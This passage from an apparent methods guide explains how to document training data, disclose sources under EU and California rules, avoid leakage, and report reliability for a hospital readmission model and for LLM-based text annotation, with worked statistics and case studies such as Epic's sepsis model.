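In case A, the records come from one hospital. If they include the months of 2020 when many people avoided hospitals, the model may predict too few readmissions for an ordinary year. The team leaves out patients who died in hospital, since they cannot return. Leaving out everyone without a fixed address because follow-up was difficult would do more harm, since the training data would contain nothing about a group that may return often.

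The *labels* are the answers that a model learns to reproduce, here whether each patient came back within 30 days. The hospital's records show only returns to the same hospital. Suppose 15% of patients return to some hospital, but one in five of them goes to a different hospital. The records then show 12%, and the model learns to predict 12%. If the patients who go elsewhere mostly live across the river, the model also wrongly learns that living there lowers the risk of returning.

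Some labels need human judgement. Suppose two nurses independently read the files of 500 returning patients and decide whether each return was planned, such as a second operation, or unplanned. They agree on 450, or 90%. But each nurse calls 90% of the returns unplanned, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if they assigned those labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

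κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The nurses' kappa of 0.44 is mediocre. Of the 50 returns that the first nurse called planned, the second agreed on only 25. Readers who saw only "90% agreement" would trust these labels too much.

Missing values are easy to hide because a column looks complete once someone has filled its gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording in the datasheet why the team chose its method of filling gaps, why it did not delete the incomplete records, and what a filled cell means. For example, doctors often skip a blood test because the patient seems well. If the team fills those gaps with the average result of the patients who were tested, its healthiest patients will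 look moderately ill.

Cleaning can remove real patients along with errors. A rule that deletes every hospital stay longer than 90 days catches mistyped dates, but also deletes the records of the few patients who really stayed four months. Consent affects who is in the data, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree. The licence or access rules determine whether anyone else can check the work.

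A short datasheet for case A could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | What the team in case A could write |
|---|---|
| Source and dates | Electronic records of one city hospital, discharges from January 2022 to December 2025 |
| Included | 40,000 admissions of 29,300 adults who stayed at least one night |
| Left out | Patients who died in hospital or moved to another hospital (2,150 admissions) |
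| Group make-up | 53% women; 18% aged 80 or over; 7% needed an interpreter; no dialysis patients, because the hospital has no dialysis unit |
| Labels | Unplanned return to this hospital within 30 days, according to the admission code; we cannot see returns to other hospitals |
| Agreement | Two nurses classified 500 returns as planned or unplanned: 90% agreement, kappa 0.44 |
| Missing values | Living situation missing for 11%; we added a "not recorded" category instead of guessing |
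| Cleaning | Removed 312 duplicate records; checked stays over 90 days by hand and kept the real ones |
| Consent and access | The ethics committee waived individual consent; 410 patients had opted out of research; other researchers can apply to the hospital for access |

### How a gap becomes a failure

The absence of dialysis patients from the training data can cause errors when another hospital adopts the model. Suppose one of the 20 variables is the number of outpatient visits in the past year. At the first hospital, people who keep regular appointments tend to stay out of hospital, so the model learns that many visits mean a low risk. Dialysis patients visit about three times a week because their kidneys have failed. The model was trained without such patients, so it places them among the safest.

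The second hospital has a dialysis unit. Its first 2,000 discharges might turn out like this (invented numbers):

| Patients | Returned within 30 days | Of these, flagged by the model | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients (100) | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Everyone else (1,900) | 225 | 135 | 60% |
| All (2,000) | 260 | 138 | 53% |

The model misses nearly every dialysis patient who returns, but a manager who looked only at the bottom row would see a drop from 60% to 53% and might attribute it to chance. The first team could not have discovered this problem from its 8,000 test admissions, which also contained no dialysis patients. But a doctor at the second hospital who read the group make-up row would know not to rely on the model for these patients.

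A hospital missing from the training data may also keep its records by different rules. If it counts a night in the emergency department as a stay and the hospital in the training data did not, "earlier hospital stays" means something different in each place, and many of its patients' scores will be too high.

### What companies disclose about general-purpose models

The team in case A can fill in a datasheet because it has the records. Companies that build general-purpose models have theirs too, but competition and copyright lawsuits give them reasons to say little. The newest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, has twelve items on how a company acquired its data and five on the data's properties: size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate the dataset. Wan and colleagues give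 the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Company | Acquisition (out of 12) | Properties (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 2 each | 1 each |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

The average scores are 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, and without IBM the average for properties would be about 8%. The questions are not very demanding, since they cover only the five largest sources of each kind. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their weights, but of the five properties, they disclosed only the size of the dataset. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, so one strict scorer is unlikely to explain the low scores.

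### The European summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires some of this information. Every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the model is open-source, must publish a summary of the model's training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and may also help researchers evaluate a model's limitations.

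The form has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the size of its training data in very broad ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The second covers the sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, web pages, user data and text produced by other models. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The summary must cover every stage of training, but providers can omit the exact mix of sources and describe many private datasets in general terms.

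The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A developer's public summary can show authors the scale and some of the sources of a model's training data. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The company also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models.

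OpenAI's summary names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages released in dated editions, and does not give the edition. It describes the websites OpenAI crawled by type, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals", without naming any. This is partly because the official rules are inconsistent. OpenAI's answer fits the looser wording in the main text of the Commission's notice, which calls for a narrative summary of the most relevant domain names, but a footnote and the FAQ refer to a list of the top 10% of domains.

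Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of them work, continues the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one.

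The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ and C, and the one shared by Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The French company Pleias got A+ twice for its Baguettotron and Monad models. The grades have no legal force, and the lab calls its count of missing summaries preliminary. Some of the models counted as missing a summary may legally share another model's. The lab also cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

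### California's law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that are available to the public in California and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the kinds of labels, any cleaning, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. This list is closer to a datasheet than the EU form is, but the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be and sets no fine of its own.

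OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted general descriptions of their data sources under the law. xAI also sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would violate its freedom of speech and force it to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Even a complete list of sources would not show which documents led to a particular answer. One way to estimate this is an *influence function*, which approximates how the model would change if one example had been missing from training. Its formula for the change in the weights is

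change in weights ≈ H⁻¹ × g

where g is the slope of the error on that example at the final weights, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around them. A tiny model shows what the approximation does. Suppose five patients stayed 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 days, and the model has one weight, its prediction for everyone. With an error of ½(w − y)² per patient, training sets w to the mean, which is 6. For the 16-day patient, g is 6 − 16 = −10 and H is 5, so the formula predicts that removing this patient would lower w by 2, to 4. The mean of the other four is actually 3.5.

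To get the effect on an output, researchers multiply the change in the weights by the rate at which the output varies with them. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so they also have to approximate H. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential passages often only shared words with the output, while in larger ones they were more often related in meaning. A passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer.

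These patterns are informative, but the estimate for any one document is uncertain. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the error and that removing the example would move the weights only slightly. Training a large network does not exactly reach a minimum, and when researchers have retrained networks without an example, the result has often differed from the estimate.

The other approach is to search the training text. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool does this for the institute's open Olmo models. It finds long runs of words in an answer that appear verbatim in the training data, favours the rarer ones, and displays the documents that contain them. A search over trillions of tokens takes seconds. If the researchers in case B used an Olmo model, they could search its training data for sentences from their coding manual.

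If an exact search of the training data finds a sentence the model wrote, the sentence was in the data, but the model might have written it without having seen it there, particularly if it is a common phrase. Finding no match shows even less, because exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, considers this a serious problem for claims that a language model has discovered something new. Mossel wants anyone who makes such a claim to publish the full training data in searchable form, along with the training code, the model and the complete conversation, but concedes that the data could still contain the result in another wording or language.

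This objection is strongest for small results, which somebody may have published in an obscure place. It is much weaker for a famous problem that specialists have tried to solve for decades, because they would probably have noticed a solution on the public web.

### Models with public training data

An author who needs to know the training data can choose a model whose developers publish it, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus. Mozilla notes that the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus released the model's weights, data and training code. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Pleias models also use datasets that anyone can download.

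IBM's Granite is a less certain case. Mossel writes that its data are public, and Wan and colleagues gave Granite 3.3 full marks for data. But those marks require only that some third party has access to the data and that the description is detailed enough for others to recreate them. The AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for several newer Granite 4 models. An author should therefore check that the data for the exact model version are available to download, and give the dataset's version number in the paper.

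These models are generally less capable than the leading hosted ones. The researchers in case B could measure the difference on their task by having both kinds of model label 500 answers that human coders have already labelled. If the hosted model agrees with the coders on 88% of the answers and the open one on 85%, knowing the training data may justify the three-point drop in agreement.

### What the users of a hosted model can still say

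Suppose the researchers keep gpt-4o-2024-11-20. OpenAI released it before August 2025, so no EU summary is due until August 2027. The company does give a *knowledge cut-off*, the date a model's training data are supposed to end, which is October 2023 for this model.

A cut-off is approximate, because developers may add newer material in later stages of training. OpenAI reports that its web crawling for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026, but that it collected some data as late as 6 August. The snapshot's date is a firmer limit. If the researchers recorded their interviews in spring 2025, the November 2024 snapshot cannot have been trained on them, provided OpenAI has kept its promise not to change it.

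If a member of the research team pasted interviews into ChatGPT with training switched on, OpenAI may have used them to train a newer model. That would compromise any attempt to repeat the study with the newer model, and the interviewees may never have agreed to their interviews being used this way. The paper should therefore state how the team sent the interviews to the model and which data settings it used.

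The list of synthetic sources is also useful to other teams. Suppose a team labels its answers with GPT-6 Astra, checks the labels with GPT-5.5, and reports that the two models agree on 93%. Since GPT-6 Astra trained partly on GPT-5.5's output, the two may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than the same figure from two unrelated models. The team can cite OpenAI's summary to show that the models are related.

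For the GPT-4o study, the authors could write (the details are invented):

OpenAI states a knowledge cut-off of October 2023 for gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and does not publish a full list of its training sources or the share of each language. We recorded the interviews in spring 2025 and have not published them, so the snapshot's training data cannot include them. The data may include similar interviews and published descriptions of our categories. We compared the model's labels with those of human coders separately for English and Polish answers.

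The last sentence limits what the paper can conclude. If the model agrees with the coders on 90% of the English answers and 78% of the Polish ones, the authors can report the gap and correct for it. They cannot attribute it to a lack of Polish training text, because they do not know how much there was. They also have no evidence about how well the model would label answers in Czech.

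## Reporting how reliable the system is

A single accuracy figure can hide a gap like the one between English and Polish answers, and it can mislead even more when the outcome is rare.

### From accuracy to alarms

Suppose the team in case A tests its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 return to hospital within 30 days. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of returning patients it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of the other patients it correctly leaves unflagged, is 90%. (These numbers are invented, and are more flattering than those in earlier examples to keep the arithmetic simple.)

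| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |

The model is right about 890 of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 89%. A model that never flagged anyone would be right about 900 and score 90%. A ward nurse who has to respond to the alarms would rather know that only 80 of the 170, or 47%, are right. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value* (PPV), and it depends on how common the outcome is:

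PPV = (sensitivity × share who return) / [sensitivity × share who return + (1 − specificity) × share who do not]

On a ward where only 2% of patients return, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 14% of alarms would be right. A paper therefore has to state how many of the test patients had the outcome. The AUC doesn't replace these figures, because it measures how well the model ranks patients, not how well it performs at a particular threshold.

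Calibration matters if doctors also use the predicted risk itself. The team can check calibration by grouping patients with similar predictions and counting how many return. The last column shows a second hospital where the model gives the same predictions, but half as many patients return because follow-up care is better.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Returned, first hospital | Returned, second hospital |
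|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 830 | 2.4% | 20 (2.4%) | 10 (1.2%) |
| Medium | 100 | 30% | 30 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| High | 70 | 71% | 50 (71%) | 25 (36%) |

The model ranks the second hospital's patients almost as well as the first's. The AUC, calculated from these three groups, falls only from 0.87 to 0.85. But every risk the model states at the second hospital is twice the true one, so a doctor who tells a patient "about 70%" should be saying "about 35%". Good calibration isn't enough either, since a model that gave every patient at the first hospital a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing whom to help.

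All these figures come from a limited number of patients, so they need a margin of error. For a share p measured on n patients, the usual 95% confidence interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For sensitivity, n is the number of patients who returned. If 100 returned, a measured sensitivity of 80% has an interval of 72–88%. On the full test set of 8,000 admissions, 800 of which led to a return, the interval narrows to 77–83%. The formula treats admissions as independent, although some patients have several. The team can allow for this by repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test data, keeping all of each patient's admissions together, and recalculating sensitivity each time.

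Intervals matter most for small groups. Patients who need an interpreter account for 560 of the 8,000 test admissions, and 56 of those led to a return. If the model flagged 36 of the 56, its sensitivity for this group is 64% (interval 52% to 77%), compared with 81% for everyone else. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. With only ten such returns, the interval would have been too wide for the team to say much about the gap.

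### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a model that predicts it, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a University of Michigan team's test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays there, which found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alarm for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

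Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alarms raised after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. Readers who saw only "AUC 0.83" could not have known any of this.

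Results varied widely outside the Michigan hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

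| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (score out of 100) | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

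Two details of the method affect how far these figures can be trusted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. The figures therefore exclude these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarms were also live during the test, and a doctor who sees an alarm may order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so an alarm may have made a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model came into use.

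### How leakage inflates a test

Authors can also overstate accuracy even when the hospital and definition stay the same, if information from the test patients leaks into training. For example, suppose a team has ten patients and 1,024 variables, each of which is a series of coin tosses.

1. The team compares every variable with the outcomes of all ten patients. The chance that a given variable matches all ten is 1 in 1,024, so on average one does.
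2. It keeps that variable and discards the rest.
3. Only then does it split the patients, five for training and five for testing.
4. The variable predicts all five test outcomes correctly, and the team reports 100% accuracy.

If the team had split the patients first, it would have found about 32 variables that matched the five training patients. Any of these would have been right about half the time on the other five.

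Real cases of leakage are harder to notice. The 40,000 admissions in case A belong to 29,300 people, so a random split of admissions puts some patients in both the training and test data. A flexible model can then partly recognise individuals, so the team should keep all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split. Filling in missing values with an average calculated from all patients also leaks a little information across the split. A feature recorded after the patient has returned leaks much more.

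Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by its latest update in May 2024. One review of studies predicting court decisions and other legal outcomes found such problems in 156 of 171 papers, and a neuroimaging review found them in 18 of 122. The list collects only reviews that found errors, so it can't give a rate for science as a whole. Its compilers suspect that the total is "a vast underestimate" because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample (AI Snake Oil, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*).

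Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four papers from leading political science journals that reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression. All four had leakage. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and another used features that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

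Readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone, so a sentence such as "we tested the model on held-out data" is not enough. Under the checklist in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), researchers should explain how they kept the test data out of every preparatory step, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each feature is legitimate.

### Test material that a language model has already read

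With a hosted language model, authors can split their own data perfectly and still have leakage, because the developer may have trained the model on the test material. Suppose a model labels new texts correctly 80% of the time, but 30% of a public test set was in its training data with the answers, and it remembers all of those. Its measured accuracy is

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 80% = 86%

The authors can't look up the 30%, because no company in the survey by Wan and colleagues adequately disclosed such overlap. They can instead compare accuracy on texts published before and after the model's release, or write new test items. Lower accuracy on the newer texts suggests the model had memorised the older ones, although the newer texts may be harder.

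In case B the researchers avoid this problem by testing on unpublished interviews, but they can create another form of leakage, for example by trying 20 prompts on the same 200 hand-coded answers and reporting the accuracy of the best one. Even if every prompt had a true accuracy of 85%, the highest score would be about 90% if the prompts' errors were unrelated, and somewhat lower if the prompts tended to fail on the same answers. The researchers should choose the prompt on one hand-coded sample and measure its accuracy on another.

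### The language model as a measuring instrument

The researchers in case B want to know how common a theme is, so the model works as their measuring instrument, and they have to correct for its errors. Suppose 5% of the 5,000 answers express fear, and the model detects fear with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The share it labels "fear" is

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0425 + 0.0475 = 9%

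The paper would report nearly twice the true share, because the few errors among the 4,750 answers without fear outnumber the correct detections. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and they correct it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%

The formula needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and these come from hand-coded answers. If the specificity were really 94% and not 95%, the corrected share would be 3.8%. This makes the formula a poor choice when the hand-coded answers are a random sample of the same interviews. In that case, the researchers can check how often each label is right:

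true share = share labelled "fear" × share of those labels that are right + share not labelled "fear" × share of those that should have been

In a random sample of 500, they might find that 21 of the 45 "fear" labels are right and that 4 of the other 455 answers also express fear. The estimated share of answers that express fear is then 0.09 × 21/45 + 0.91 × 4/455 = 5%. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the share among these 5,000 answers.

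| Method | Margin with 500 hand-coded answers | Hand-coded answers needed for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±2.4 points | 1,900 |
| Hand-coded sample alone, without the model | ±1.8 points | 1,340 |
| Checking how often each label is right | ±1.4 points | 930 |

In the middle row, hand-coding 500 answers and ignoring the model gives a better estimate than the classic formula, and the best method is only modestly better than hand-coding alone. For a rare theme, the model's main use may be to find the passages worth reading.

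Uneven errors are worse because they can create a false difference between groups. Suppose fear is equally common among younger and older interviewees, but the model's specificity is 95% for the younger group and 90% for the older group, because older interviewees describe ordinary worries in stronger words. The model would find fear in 9% of the younger group's answers and about 14% of the older group's, and the researchers would report a generational difference that does not exist. They should therefore measure error rates separately for any groups they compare.

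In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated three annotators labelling 10,000 patient records to estimate a drug's effect on side effects, and the least accurate annotator's labels gave the estimate closest to the truth. The true effect was 1.0 (in log-odds). The least accurate annotator mislabelled 15% of records at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed side effects in treated patients, which gave 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in untreated patients, which gave 1.43.

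### When another model or prompt changes the conclusion

Yang and Wang then repeated the scoring on essays from a real trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models all showed a benefit too, but a smaller one, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the effect closest to 0.44. In a second study, of Russian state television news, results from some models supported the original finding that broadcasts credit officials with good economic news, while results from others suggested that broadcasts blame officials for bad news.

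The largest test of this kind is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using several prompts per task. GPT-4o, the model in case B, had the lowest error rate. Its labels still showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With both kinds of hypothesis weighted equally, about 31% of the conclusions from GPT-4o's labels were wrong, compared with 50% for the smallest models.

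These figures depend partly on how the researchers counted errors. They counted it as an error if the human labels gave a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels gave 0.051, though the two results are practically the same. Other factors could have reduced the number of errors. The researchers dropped texts on which human coders disagreed, which made the tasks easier than usual, and the labels were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found on three datasets that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

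Researchers can also use this flexibility to get a result they want. By choosing among the models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Readers can't detect this in a paper that reports only one combination, so authors should choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and list every combination they tried. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) raises the more basic concern that if another researcher's wording of the same instruction changes the labels, it is unclear what the labels measure.

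Hand-coded answers again offer some protection against false positives. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave 30–40%. Statistical corrections for regressions also controlled false positives, but could make the analysis miss many more real differences.

### Variation between identical runs

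Even small changes in settings or the computing environment can sometimes alter a model's outputs substantially, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns. When nothing changes between runs, the differences are often tiny. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on a set of political advertisements and got F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value:

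F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Gemma 4 was thus almost perfectly consistent but not very accurate. The F1 score can also stay the same when individual labels change, because two runs can make the same number of errors on different answers. If those answers come from a small group in the study, the study's conclusion may change. Authors should therefore report how many labels changed between runs and repeat the main analysis with each run's labels.

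Results can vary more over longer periods. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same tasks over several months and found enough variation to affect statistical significance. A Llama model on the researchers' own computer varied less than human coders, so some of the variation comes from using hosted models, which providers can change. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest judging a replication by whether it falls within a range stated in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average, instead of expecting identical labels.

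### Whether tested reliability can replace an explanation

The researchers in both cases can measure all of this without knowing why their model works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should use models people can read for serious decisions, and that, contrary to common belief, these models need not be less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as patient records, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the bigger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

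Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. Some judges may not realise that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, whereas anyone can see what the three rules leave out.

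The opposing argument starts from medicine, where doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trusting convincing explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of how cancer spreads seemed to require it, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, patients need proof that something works, and preferring a readable model to a more accurate one is a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend readable models against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

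The comparison with drugs holds only if the system is tested under conditions like those in which it will be used. In one well-known example, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models did, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept many of them alive. The prediction was correct for the records, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. More testing on the same records would not have revealed the danger, but a person reading a simple model could have spotted it. A trial in which hospitals used the predictions to make decisions could also have revealed it, though at some risk to the patients.

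*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system determined whether each image needed one radiologist or two, and it marked suspicious areas.

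| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main outcome, because it covers the cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and this result met that standard. It did not show that the rate had fallen, since the interval includes 1. The trial also showed that screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, which the researchers could establish without explaining how the network works.

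The trial tested one system alongside Swedish radiologists. It can't show what would happen with other scanners, in a population with different cancer rates, or if a hospital let the software decide alone. The results also may not apply to a later version, since Larsen and colleagues found that an update can change which women a product flags. Unlike a drug, which has the same chemical composition in every country, a model depends on local equipment and records as well as on patients.

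Tested reliability can therefore replace an explanation when the model version, the patients and the way the model is used are the same as in the test. It is a weaker substitute when any of these changes, and it is no substitute for a patient who wants to know the reason for one decision. Rudin's argument is most persuasive for case A, where the data has 20 meaningful columns. The team should fit a logistic regression to the same data and, if it does about as well, use it instead of the boosted trees. In case B, the researchers have no readable model that handles free text equally well, so their evidence has to come from the hand-coded sample.

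### A minimum statement for each case

The team in case A could write (the details are invented):

"We tested the final model on 8,000 admissions of patients not in the training data; 10% led to an unplanned return within 30 days. The model flagged 80% of these (95% interval 77–83%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, so 47% of alarms were right. Among patients with a high predicted risk, the average prediction was 71% and 70% returned. For patients who needed an interpreter, the model flagged 64% of returns (52–77%). We chose the variables, settings and threshold without using the test patients. Staff record all 20 variables before discharge. A logistic regression flagged 78% of returns with the same number of alarms. We have not tested the model at another hospital or on dialysis patients."

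The logistic regression in that statement is so close to the boosted trees that a reviewer could fairly ask why the team did not use it.

The researchers in case B could write (also invented):

"The model labelled 9% of the 5,000 answers 'fear'. Two people who could not see its labels coded a random 500 answers, none of which we had used to write the prompt. The model found 21 of the 25 answers that expressed fear (84%, 95% interval 65–94%) and wrongly labelled 24 of the other 475 'fear'. After correcting for these errors, we estimate that 5% of the answers expressed fear (3.6–6.4%). In three identical runs, 96% of answers received the same label each time. We repeated the comparison between age groups with a second model and four other wordings of the prompt. The difference was in the same direction every time but was not significant in two of the repeats, so we treat it as tentative."

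## Where the details go: methods section, supplement and repository

Those two statements cover only reliability. Adding the training settings, the datasheet and the notes on attribution scores would make the description of case A's model longer than many methods sections. Statistics and software have posed the same problem, and journals have long had rules about what to report for both.

### The precedent in statistics and software

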